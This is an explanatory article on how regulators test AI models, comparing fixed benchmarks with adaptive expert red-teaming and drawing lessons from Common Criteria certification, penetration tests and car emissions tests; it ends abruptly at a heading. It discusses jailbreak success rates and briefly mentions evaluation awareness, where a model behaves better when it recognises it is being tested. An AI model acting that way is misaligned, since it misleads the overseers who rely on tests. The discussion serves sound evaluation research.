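# Fixed test protocols and adaptive expert assessment in the regulation of AI

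## What fixed protocols and adaptive assessments are

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly want AI models to be tested. A regulator can use a fixed protocol, which gives every model the same tasks in the same way, or an adaptive assessment, in which skilled people examine each model and decide what to try as they go. Much of the debate about regulatory testing concerns how much of each to use.

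The models at issue are mainly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the "agents" that developers build on them, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. These models are harder to test than cars. A car has one main job, and a crash test imitates the main way it goes wrong. A language model can do thousands of things, its developer does not know what customers will do with it, and nobody can explain its answers from its internal workings.

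In a fixed protocol, the designers set the tasks, conditions and scoring in advance and apply them identically to every system. The most common kind in AI is the benchmark, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the second *International AI Safety Report* as a standardised test on "a fixed set of tasks". For example, a benchmark might consist of several hundred questions from a school history exam, each with a known answer. A script gives the model every question, compares its replies with the answer key and calculates the percentage correct. Anyone who has the questions can run the same test on another model later and compare the scores.

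In an adaptive assessment, experts choose and change what they try according to how the system responds. Suppose a virologist has four weeks with a model and wants to know whether it would help a novice do something dangerous. On the first day she asks directly and the model refuses. She then breaks the request into ordinary textbook questions, gets answers that are partly wrong, and spends the second week following up on the parts that are right. Her questions in the third week depend on what she has learned by then, so they could not have been written in advance. Elliot Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, described a shorter version, giving an expert a system and seeing what they can do in ten hours, in Frazier, Jones and Patja (2024), *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing*.

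Red-teaming means deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a system fail or cause harm. It overlaps with adaptive assessment but is not the same thing, though people often treat the two as one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a methods paper, draws the usual contrast, describing benchmarks as using fixed inputs and red-teaming as dynamic and adversarial. But a program that sends a stored list of attacks to every model is red-teaming by a fixed protocol, and an expert who explores a model's abilities without attacking it is doing adaptive assessment without red-teaming. The loose use of the word causes trouble. At a December 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, participants agreed that the field had no best practices for red-teaming (CSET, 2025).

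### Five things a regulator can fix

Regulators rarely face an all-or-nothing choice between fixed and adaptive testing, because they can fix each part of a test separately. The test items are the questions, tasks or attacks. Scoring covers the rule for deciding what counts as a failure, the person or program that applies it, and the formula that combines the verdicts into one number. The procedure is how testers run the items, including the model's settings, the tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, how long the testers have and what access the developer gives them. A regulator can also fix the tester's qualifications, either by listing them or by requiring accreditation, which is formal recognition by an authorised body that a tester is competent and impartial. It can also fix the form of the report, even where it doesn't specify how testers should do their work.

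The European Union's scheme for the most capable models combines fixed and adaptive elements. Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges the providers of these models to evaluate them, and the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) offers a voluntary way of meeting that duty. The Code's chapter on these models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, gives detailed standards for evaluators' qualifications and time, but no list of questions or common pass mark. A suitable evaluator, for instance, holds a doctorate relevant to the risk, has worked in the field for three years, or has designed a published evaluation method. For most risks, an appropriate evaluation period is at least 20 business days. Where appropriate, the evaluators also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

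The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends almost the reverse in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its guidance for outside testers who run automated tests. Under this guidance, scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to learn the most that each model can do. A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fixes the method for building tests but not their content. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four stages, by which an organisation builds its own tests. A protocol could also fix only what is reported. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a minimum list of figures to accompany any report that testers found nothing,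 whatever method they used.

| Scheme | Test items | Scoring | Procedure | Tester's qualifications | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run as published | Fixed | Fixed | Mostly fixed | Open | Open |
| Guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Tester chooses among existing tests | Same for all models in a comparison | Prompts may vary by model; tester records each change | Open | Results with settings and uncertainty |
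| EU Code | Open | Open | Minimum standards for effort, access and time | Indicative list | Model Report to the EU AI Office |
| Template by Kaur | Open | Open | Open | Open | Fixed list of figures |

### Validity, reproducibility, comparability and elicitation

Whether a mixture of fixed protocols and adaptive assessment is sensible depends on what the results are needed for. Evaluators use a handful of terms to describe this, several of them from the social sciences.

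Internal validity means that a result is accurate within the test setting. A sample that is too small undermines it, as does a model having seen the test questions during training. Construct validity means that the test measures what people say it measures. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the deliberately absurd example of a safety test that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". This definition is precise and easy to apply, but it has nothing to do with safety. They find a similar problem in a published study that used 160 "harmful" requests to measure how often models broke companies' usage policies. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. They also judged that only one of the ten requests about political activity would clearly break the policy if a model complied.

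A test result has external validity if it holds in real use. Jones gives the example of a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, which can show that a model has stored the knowledge but not whether a person could use it to cause mass casualties. The wording of prompts also affects external validity. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur concedes that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because ordinary queries are not attacks and a set of attack prompts should look different from them.

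Reproducibility means that the same procedure, run again with the same data, code and conditions, gives a consistent result. Fixed protocols have a large advantage here, but they aren't perfectly reproducible, because a language model's answers can vary between runs even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Reproducibility is more doubtful for red-teaming. Bengio and colleagues list several factors that can change what a red team finds, including who is on the team, their instructions and the number of rounds of attack. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a proposal for common standards in testing general-purpose AI, says that reproducibility may not apply to every type of evaluation, but asks evaluators to justify its absence.

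Comparability is the degree to which results for different systems, testers or dates can be validly compared. It is easily lost when test procedures differ. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with a request that it should refuse. One had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that make a system do what the attacker wants) of 89%, the other 31%. But the two percentages measured different things, because a program had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request for the first jailbreak, while the second had a single response per request. If a model complies only one time in a hundred, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

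Scoring every model the same way does not guarantee comparable results either. In another of their examples, attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and an automated judge classifies 80% of the responses from each model correctly. But the judge undercounts successful attacks on one model and overcounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%, and the models appear to differ in safety.

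Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. Using the same prompt for every model makes results easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model badly reveals little about what that model could do. Good elicitation requires someone to try things, look at the results and try again, so most serious tests involve some adaptive work, including those with fixed questions.

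### What regulators use tests for

A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model cares about the worst the model can do in real use, so elicitation and external validity matter most. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies and governments already base highly consequential release decisions partly on benchmarks and similar evaluations. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and who starts with no view either way. To distinguish a model that fails on 1% of prompts from one that fails half as often, this regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure. To make the same distinction at a failure rate of one in 10,000, it needs 92,097, far more than any public benchmark in Kaur's review contains.

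When a regulator compares firms, a somewhat unrealistic test can still rank them fairly, provided it is equally unrealistic for all of them. The regulator must avoid mistaking differences in test method for differences in safety.

In court, a test result has to convince people who did not see the test, so it matters most that the result is reproducible and that the procedure is recorded well enough for the other side to repeat it. One reproducible instance may be enough to prove that a model can produce a forbidden output, and how the expert found it matters little. Proving that a company did what the law required takes more, because someone must first have settled what the law required. A fixed protocol can settle this only if the law gives it that effect. Signatories of the EU AI Office's Code, for example, recognise that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with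 the AI Act.

A fixed list of questions is poor at warning of new dangers, because it covers only those that people had thought of when they wrote it. Chouldechova and colleagues call red-teaming that looks for new dangers an "existence proof". It produces examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for, and is useful even without a rate or ranking.

### An invented example

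An invented numerical example shows how the approaches differ. Two companies have models with exactly the same weaknesses.

A regulator first puts 1,000 fixed prompts to each model, and neither fails once. If a model's true failure rate on such prompts is *p*, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The regulator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound, a shortcut that Kaur credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

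This bound is useful but limited. A failure rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million such prompts daily. The bound also holds only for prompts of the kind tested. If the models fail only in long conversations, or in Welsh, and the 1,000 prompts are single questions in English, a test with no failures puts no limit on how often the models fail in those other settings. Finally, the bound assumes that the prompts are independent. If the designers wrote them in families of ten near-paraphrases, a model that handles one will tend to handle the others in its family, and 1,000 prompts may provide only as much information as about 500 independent ones.

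Now suppose the regulator sends experts to test both companies' models, and that on each model they find an average of one serious flaw per 100 hours, with the same chance in every hour. The probability of finding nothing in *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/100), which is about 67% for 40 hours and 2% for 400 hours. If the experts spend 40 hours on the first model and 400 on the second, there is about a 66% chance that they find serious flaws only in the second. Even with 40 hours on each, there is about a 44% chance that they find serious flaws in one model but not the other. Finding nothing in 40 hours shows, with 95% confidence, only that such experts find fewer than about 7.5 flaws per 100 hours, a limit seven and a half times the true rate.

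Even this calculation overstates the experts' chances of finding a flaw, because it treats each hour as independent. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each shaped by the last, as a single trial. Suppose that half of all teams know the right technique and find two flaws per 100 hours, while the other half never find any. The average is still one flaw per 100 hours, but a single team working 400 hours now has about a 50% chance of finding nothing. If five different teams work 80 hours each, the chance that they all find nothing is only about 8%. For the same money, the regulator is much more likely to find a flaw by using several teams that work independently.

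An adaptive campaign can still provide stronger evidence than a fixed test. If a team's campaign would break nine out of ten unsafe models and only one in ten acceptable ones, a single clean campaign shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. In Kaur's illustration, where an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, a benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match that. But the calculation depends on knowing the team's hit rate, which can be measured by giving the team a model known to be unsafe and seeing whether they catch it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the rate.

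### Four disputes

Four disputes recur wherever regulators have had to make this choice: over comparability, gaming, checkbox compliance and speed.

One objection to expert assessments is that they are hard to compare, because two reports may differ only because the experts differed. CSET recommends more standardisation so that testers can claim that one system went through a better red-teaming exercise than another. The reply is that a regulator looking for faults does not need to rank anyone. The objection matters more when more of the regulator's work consists of treating firms alike.

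The standard objection to fixed tests is that companies can game them. As Jones put it in Frazier and colleagues, a company with a public benchmark also has the answer sheet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore calls for evaluation materials to be kept secure and maintained over time. A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it would in use. Experts who improvise are harder to prepare for, but a company can still game their assessments by choosing a friendly tester or limiting what the tester sees.

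Checkbox compliance means meeting the letter of a requirement without achieving the safety it was written for. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study comparing benchmarks with the EU's rules, describes a fundamental disconnect between what popular benchmarks measure and what the AI Act requires, so a company could run all of them and learn little about the risks the law addresses. Expert assessment can also become checkbox compliance. CSET points out that when a company promises to red-team a model for safety, people tend to assume the model will be safe afterwards.

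Automated benchmarks are quick and cheap to run. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and someone has to write a harder one. Experts can change their questions on the day a new model arrives, but they need weeks with each model, and there are few of them.

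## Common Criteria certification and penetration testing in IT security

Buyers of security products faced the choice between fixed tests and expert assessment long before anyone proposed regulating chatbots. A government department cannot take apart a firewall it buys, so it relies on someone else to examine it. The main system for such examinations is the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) that North American and European governments drew up in the 1990s by merging their national rules. Laboratories follow a companion document, the Common Evaluation Methodology, which sets out what to check. US agencies generally may buy a product for national security systems only if it has Common Criteria certification.

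The standard has room for both approaches, and the countries that use it came to disagree about which one to rely on.

### How a product gets its certificate

The vendor first chooses which part of its product to have examined, known as the target of evaluation. It then writes a security target, a document listing what that part does to protect itself and its users. A router's security target might list the encryption methods the router accepts and state that it rejects expired certificates. Evaluators examine the product only against this document.

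Two router makers working independently would write different security targets. Protection profiles reduce this problem by providing a template of security requirements for a category of products, such as smart cards or network devices. A vendor can base its own security target on the profile.

The vendor also chooses how thoroughly the evaluators examine the product. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1 the evaluators mostly test the product's functions against its documentation. At EAL4 they also study its design and some of its source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a formal mathematical description of the design. A higher level means a more thorough examination, not necessarily a more secure product. A device with few security functions can reach a high level if the evaluators examine those functions thoroughly.

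The vendor selects and pays an accredited laboratory to examine the product. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the work from the experience of a former evaluator. The evaluator unboxes the device, follows the vendor's manual to reach the configuration under test, and spends much of the time testing how the device handles faults, for instance by presenting deliberately broken digital certificates to see whether it rejects them for the right reason. The laboratory records its verdicts in a confidential technical report. A national certifying authority reviews the report, issues the certificate and publishes a shorter account.

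Other countries then accept the certificate under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), a review of the standard's uses, counted 17 members that issue certificates and 14 that only accept them. A large part of the system's appeal is that a vendor can pay for one evaluation and sell in all of these countries. The arrangement also means that a ministry in one country relies on the judgement of a laboratory in another.

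### Where expert judgement enters

Much of an evaluation consists of checking claims. If a security target lists twelve encryption methods and the device offers nine, the claim is false, and any competent evaluator will find this. But the vulnerability analysis, which the standard labels AVA_VAN, depends on judgement. Evaluators look for weaknesses, form hypotheses about how an attacker might use them, and try the attacks. As Patel points out, the standard can prescribe this process but not the step of finding an unknown flaw. How deep the analysis goes depends on the evaluator's skill and curiosity and on the time left.

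The standard grades the analysis in five levels according to the attacker the product should withstand. To decide whether a successful attack counts against the product, evaluators add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack needs, so harder attacks score higher. The product passes a level if every working attack the evaluators know of scores at least the minimum for that level.

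| AVA_VAN level | Attacker to withstand | Minimum score of any working attack | Lowest EAL that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 10 | EAL1 |
| 2 | Basic | 10 | EAL2 |
| 3 | Enhanced-basic | 14 | EAL4 |
| 4 | Moderate | 20 | EAL5 |
| 5 | High | 25 | EAL6 |

Levels 1 and 2 assume the same attacker, but at level 1 the evaluators search only public sources for possible weaknesses, while at level 2 they also use the product's design documents.

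In an invented example scored with the general points table in version 3.1 of the methodology, evaluators break into a device in under two weeks (2 points). They judge that the attack needs an expert (6), some restricted design information (3), easy access to the device (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 16, so the device passes at level 3 and fails at level 4. If another laboratory finds the same attack but thinks a proficient attacker could carry it out, expertise scores 3 points instead of 6. The total falls to 13, and the device fails at level 3 as well.

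The formula is therefore fixed, but its inputs are matters of opinion. This is still better than an unstructured verdict, because two laboratories that disagree can see that they differ on, for example, the attacker's expertise, and argue about that. But the points only grade attacks that evaluators have thought of, so a product passes if they miss the attack that would have failed it.

### The United States and Europe choose differently

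The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels from 2013, according to *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, an account by the vendor Black Box. NIAP had decided that the levels did not give buyers what they needed. Two firewalls could both hold an EAL4 certificate although their makers had claimed different functions, so a buyer learned little by comparing the certificates. NIAP wanted results that were achievable, repeatable and testable.

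Its solution was exact conformance. The vendor has to meet every requirement in the protection profile for its product category and add none, and laboratories follow published test activities for each requirement. This is close to a fixed protocol. The vulnerability analysis is limited to searching public sources for known flaws and trying to exploit them, and it assumes a basic attacker.

Publishing Common Criteria tests does less harm than publishing an AI benchmark. Vendors can run every test before they go to the laboratory, and Patel advises them to do so. But if a vendor changes a router so that it rejects a broken certificate in the published test, the router will usually reject one in service too, because the test checks the same behaviour the buyer wants. A language model that has memorised the answers to a test may not have the ability the test was meant to measure.

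Exact conformance also tests requirements one at a time, so it can miss faults that appear only when two functions interact. Patel also found that testing is less thorough where it is difficult. A device that receives connections is easy to test because the evaluator controls the other end, but the same device is much harder to test when it has to start the connection itself. Some failures, such as a breakdown of the random number generator, can be provoked only in a special build supplied by the vendor, not in the build it sells. All of these tests count equally as passes on the certificate.

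The method also works only if someone can list what the product should do, which Patel doubts is possible for machine learning. A tester can check a router's encryption methods one by one, but a trained classifier's behaviour is a learned function. Patel finds it unclear what the security requirements for such a component should be, or what a prescribed test of it would look like.

European authorities instead kept expert analysis at the higher assurance levels, especially for smart cards, passports and payment terminals, which attackers can physically tamper with, using lasers and probes. They recognised one another's certificates under a separate agreement, SOG-IS (2010), which aims for evaluations of a high and consistent standard.

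The worldwide arrangement showed the same difference. Under its original terms, from 2000, members accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. A new version came into force on 8 September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office and one of the larger certifiers, members now recognise certificates only up to EAL2, or those that follow a collaborative protection profile written by an international technical community. The US authorities, for example, have agreed to recognise only the EAL2 part of a German EAL5 certificate for a chip. Members therefore still recognise results that come from shared tests or shallow analysis, but no longer those that depend most on a foreign laboratory's experts.

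### How the EU tries to make expert analysis comparable

The EU has now combined its members' national schemes into one, the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), which has applied since 27 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the rules and bars vendors from assessing themselves. Certificates have two levels, "substantial" for products evaluated at AVA_VAN 1 or 2 and "high" for those at 3, 4 or 5, so the level a buyer sees depends on how strong an attacker the experts assumed.

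The regulation controls the conditions under which experts work rather than prescribing their tests. Evaluations at AVA_VAN 4 or 5 require an agreed method for that type of product, unless the national authority approves an exception. For smart cards, the method includes a shared guide to scoring attacks. A laboratory that wants to work at the "high" level must show that it can judge resistance to skilled attackers, and the national authority interviews its staff and reviews a pilot evaluation. At least every five years, certifiers from other countries visit each body that issues "high" certificates. National authorities also check a sample of at least 4% of certificates every year.

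All of this makes it more likely that two laboratories would grade the same attack alike, but it cannot guarantee that both would find it. The regulation accounts for missed attacks by continuing to apply after the certificate is issued. A vendor that learns of a possible flaw must analyse it, and report to the certifier if the flaw probably affects the product's conformity with its certificate. If the flaw is exploitable and nobody can fix it, the certifier withdraws the certificate.

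### What it costs, and what happens after a patch

An evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years, according to both Patel and *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a large study of certified products. Much of the delay comes from paperwork, because the laboratory returns documents to the vendor until they support the checks. Finding out late that the product lacks a required function is worse, because the evaluation then has to wait for new software.

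The certificate applies to one version in one configuration. When the vendor issues a security patch, customers have to either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its known vulnerability. Schemes have procedures for extending a certificate to an updated product, but Patel observes that these are far slower than attackers.

The EU's rules show how hard this is to fix. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme in December 2025, editorial changes are minor and need only a maintenance report, while removing an exploitable vulnerability counts as a major change and requires re-evaluation. This is sensible because a hurried fix to a security function can break it, but it means that fixing a serious vulnerability takes a vendor more work than making an editorial change. The scheme reduces the problem by letting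 vendors certify their patching process in advance. They may then release a patch for a critical flaw while the laboratory re-evaluates it, provided that they submit it within five working days.

Software that changes weekly is also difficult to certify. An evaluation can take several months, and by the time it ends, nobody may be running the version that the laboratory examined. Patel considers certifying the process that produces the versions and spot-checking some of them, but notes that no scheme has a workable way to do this. AI models that are updated every few weeks would pose the same difficulty, because any change to a model's weights creates a new version.

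### What researchers found in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that downloaded the public documents for every Common Criteria certificate (1,631 active and 3,725 archived) and matched the certified products to the US National Vulnerability Database by vendor, name and version. They checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of the matches correct. Of the 5,356 certificates, 362 (about 7%) were for products with at least one known flaw.

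That figure is a lower bound, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product entry in the database. More than half of those had a flaw, but this proportion is too high, since products often enter such a database because somebody has found something wrong with them. Smart cards hardly appear in the database because their makers seldom report flaws there, so the researchers left them out of the rest of the analysis.

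About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified. The low levels of analysis require little more than a search for published flaws, which could not have found these. The other 41% were already public at certification, but the vendor might have patched them in the certified version, or they might lie outside the boundary the vendor drew for the evaluation. Customers often cannot tell from the public documents.

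The researchers compared each product's assurance level with the number of its flaws and their average severity. The level was practically unrelated to the number of flaws, but higher levels went with lower severity, with a rank correlation of −0.28. For the depth of the vulnerability analysis, the correlation with severity was −0.34. The researchers call this a strong relationship, which is generous, because a correlation of −0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in rank. It also does not show that the evaluation reduced severity, since vendors who pay for a high level may be more careful to begin with or may make simpler products. Still, defenders of expert analysis would predict an association in this direction.

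The researchers also read 25 maintenance updates that vendors issued after a flaw became known. In one, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. In several, the vendor argued that the flaw fell outside the evaluated part of the product and gave its reasons in a document that is not public.

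### ROCA

In the most damaging case, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered in early 2017 that a software library in security chips made by the German company Infineon produced weak encryption keys. *Public disclosure*, the announcement by the university's cryptography centre, CRoCS, states that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5+, a high level where the plus sign stands for requirements beyond the standard EAL5.

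The keys were for RSA, a widely used method in which the public key is the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who can recover the primes from the product can impersonate the owner. This is infeasible if the primes are random. To save time, the Infineon library built each prime *p* from a formula,

*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is a fixed, known number and only *k* and *a* are secret. The possible primes were therefore a tiny fraction of what they should have been. An attacker could guess a reduced form of *a*, and for each guess use a known algorithm to calculate *k*. Ansper (2017), in a talk given in Estonia, put the number of guesses for a 2048-bit key at 2^34, about 17 billion, at 200 milliseconds each. That is more than a hundred years on one processor core but a matter of days on thousands of them. The worst-case price on rented computers was about $40,000,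 and $76 for a 1024-bit key. Nemec (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw.

The flaw became known as ROCA, after the title of that paper. Functional tests could not catch it, because encrypting and decrypting with the keys gave the right result every time. The expert analysis should have had a better chance, since at this level it was meant to cover attackers with high attack potential, but the evaluators missed the flaw too. The university team found it without inside information and without reverse-engineering the chip. They had collected a large number of keys from various smart cards for an earlier project on a different question, and noticed an unusual statistical pattern in the keys from this manufacturer.

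The consequences were worst in Estonia, where citizens use identity cards with such a chip to sign documents and to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues report that a warning sent to all EU member states in June 2017 named two certified products made by another company. The Estonian card used a different certified chip with the same faulty library, and the government did not realise it had a problem until early September, shortly before municipal elections. According to a blogger's account, anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), the government blocked the affected cards on 3 November and issued new certificates for them.

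### Passing without being secure

ROCA was a failure to find something difficult. Checkbox compliance is a different problem, and Common Criteria offers several examples of it.

The simplest way to pass is to leave the risky parts of a product outside the scope of the evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues cite a network camera that Norway's scheme certified on the assumption that its network was always trustworthy. The certification report stated that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the camera's network interface, the obvious place to start an attack. Janovsky and colleagues also cite an analysis of a version of Windows whose EAL4 certificate applied only to a well-managed community of users with no hostile intentions.

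A vendor can also declare that another system handles a function, such as checking passwords, and evaluators then assume that the function works instead of testing it. Patel adds that the instructions for reaching the certified configuration are often in a separate supplement, and that administrators may run a certified product for years without knowing that the supplement exists.

Expert analysis can be just as superficial. Patel recalls a certified device for entering bank card PINs that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal connection. Nobody in the evaluation had considered such a cheap attack. When the depth of the analysis is discretionary and the vendor chooses the laboratory, the laboratory has a commercial reason not to look too closely.

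It is uncertain how common all this is. Patel worked at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and makes no claim about frequency, and Janovsky and colleagues call the evidence of deliberate narrowing anecdotal. But the authorities evidently thought the problem real enough to act on. In February 2025 NIAP updated its rules to require that a protection profile cover "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed", according to the testing laboratory atsec. Since the December 2025 amendment, the EU's cybersecurity agency has had to publish the security target with every EUCC certificate, so buyers can check what the vendor left out.

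### What defenders say for certification

Defenders of certification usually argue that critics fault it for lacking guarantees that were never part of it. Ansper told the Estonian audience after ROCA that certificates do not certify that a product is secure against known and unknown threats. Patel similarly reads a certificate as a record that an accredited laboratory examined one version in one configuration against one document, and that a national body reviewed the work. This is true, but it is a large concession, because buyers generally want to know whether the product is safe.

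A better defence of certification is that it helps to catch and prevent ordinary faults. Laboratories find outdated components, settings that vanish after a reboot and false claims about encryption, and vendors fix many such faults beforehand because they know the laboratory will look. Vulnerability databases do not record these successes. A fair test would compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, but Janovsky and colleagues had no such comparison group. They found that the most common types of flaw in certified products resemble those in open-source software. This suggests that certification does not remove any particular kind of mistake, but the finding does not show how many mistakes certification prevents.

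Certification also produces documents that help researchers trace flaws. Janovsky and colleagues' software linked 16 certificates directly to the ROCA flaw and found 119 more that referred to them. Certification documents also helped the discoverers of Minerva, a flaw that made a certified smart card leak information, trace its likely cause to one component. The component's documentation described two sets of functions, one fast and one secure, and the card had apparently used the fast ones.

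### Penetration testing

Buyers who want to know whether someone could break into a system usually commission a penetration test, an authorised attack on the real system. It differs from certification in nearly every respect. The client and the testers agree on which systems the testers may attack, which methods they must avoid, how long they have and how much they know at the start. The testers map the system, look for weak points and try to exploit them. If they get into one machine, they use what they find there, such as a stored password, to reach the next. They then report each weakness, how they used it and how to fix it, and often return to check the repairs.

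Each step of a penetration test depends on the result of the last, so two good testers will rarely produce the same report. One may guess a weak password on the first morning and spend the rest of the fortnight exploring the internal network. Another may start with the website, find three faults in it and never reach the network. Testers also specialise, and they tend to look first for the kinds of fault they have found before.

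Disagreement between testers makes it harder to rank two companies, but it helps estimate how many flaws both testers missed. Suppose one tester finds 12 flaws and a second, working separately, finds 10, with 4 on both lists. The second tester found a third of the first tester's flaws. If the second tester also found a third of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. Together the testers found 18, so about 12 remain. Biologists estimate the size of fish populations in the same way. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Some are much easier than others, and both testers find those, so the true number remaining is probably higher. A single report can't provide even this rough estimate.

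### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators have made a form of penetration testing compulsory without prescribing the attacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial institutions that authorities select for their importance to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The test covers critical functions on live systems, because a copy would not include employees who might click on a malicious link. The rules follow TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018 and later revised to fit the new law.

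An outside intelligence provider first studies who would want to attack this particular bank and how they usually work. The bank's control team, a handful of people who know about the test, uses this research to choose at least three scenarios. The testers plan their attacks around these scenarios and then have at least twelve weeks to carry them out. The bank's defenders are not told, so the exercise also tests whether they notice. If the testers get stuck, the control team may give them a little help, such as a foothold inside the network, so that they can use the remaining weeks. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the test together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.

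The authority then attests that the test met the legal requirements, which allows authorities in other member states to accept it instead of ordering their own. It does not attest that the bank is secure, and there is no pass mark. Regulators can thus recognise one another's tests without comparing the results. They standardised the length of the attack, the roles and the testers' experience, and left the attacks to the testers. The tests therefore cannot show which of two banks is safer, and the public sees almost none of the findings.

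### Certification against the clock

Some European agencies certify products through evaluations of fixed length, a middle course between a Common Criteria evaluation, which ends when the documents are complete, and a penetration test, which ends when the client's budget runs out. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, introduced the *Certification de Sécurité de Premier Niveau* (CSPN), or first-level security certification, in 2008. A licensed laboratory normally gets 25 person-days, plus ten if the product uses cryptography, spread over about two months. Its evaluators check that the product does what its security target claims, then spend the remaining time trying to break it. The vendor doesn't have to supply the extensive design evidence that Common Criteria requires, and at ordinary consultants' rates the work costs tens of thousands of euros instead of hundreds of thousands.

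Germany's BSI followed in 2021 with the *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung* (BSZ), or accelerated security certification. The agency sets the evaluation effort for each product in advance, and the vendor must commit to supplying security updates while the certificate is valid. France and Germany recognise each other's certificates, and a European standard, EN 17640, now describes how to design evaluations of this kind.

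Fixing the time rather than the tests leaves evaluators free to follow whatever looks weak, yet a clean result still means roughly the same thing for each product, namely that competent people spent a known number of days and found no way in. If such people find one serious flaw per 100 hours on average, as in the invented example earlier, they would still find nothing in 25 eight-hour days about 14% of the time. A product can also pass because its evaluators happen to know little about that kind of product. The agencies therefore offer these certificates for products that need moderate assurance, and still send the chips in passports and bank cards through the long procedure.

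## Car emissions tests before and after the Volkswagen scandal

A manufacturer needs a national authority's approval for each new type of car before selling it in the EU, and approval requires a measurement of the exhaust. Until 2017, laboratories measured exhaust using the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a fixed protocol that regulators last amended in the 1990s. The laboratories had almost nothing to decide, whereas evaluators of smart cards decide for themselves how to attack a card.

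### The old laboratory cycle

The NEDC prescribed the car's speed for every second of a 20-minute indoor test. The wheels turned on rollers, which resisted them to simulate the car's weight and air drag. The engine started cold in a room at 20 to 30 °C, with the car's lights and air conditioning off. The driver reached 15 km/h in four seconds, held that speed for eight seconds, braked to a stop and waited, then accelerated twice more, to 32 and 50 km/h. The driver drove this pattern four times to represent town driving. A faster part followed, including ten seconds at 120 km/h.

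*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an environmental research group, explains that laboratory tests were meant to make results reproducible and comparable. Traffic, weather and driving style change how much a car emits. If two cars follow the same speeds in the same room, a difference between their results should come from the cars. Governments used the results to approve models, to enforce targets for carbon dioxide (CO2) and, in many countries, to set vehicle taxes.

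The cycle was not much like real driving, however. Its designers had lighter and less powerful cars in mind, and it allowed 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h. Manufacturers also knew every second of it in advance. Knowing the test in advance does more harm with an engine than with a router, because an engine that is clean at the test speeds can be dirty at others.

### Tuning cars to the test

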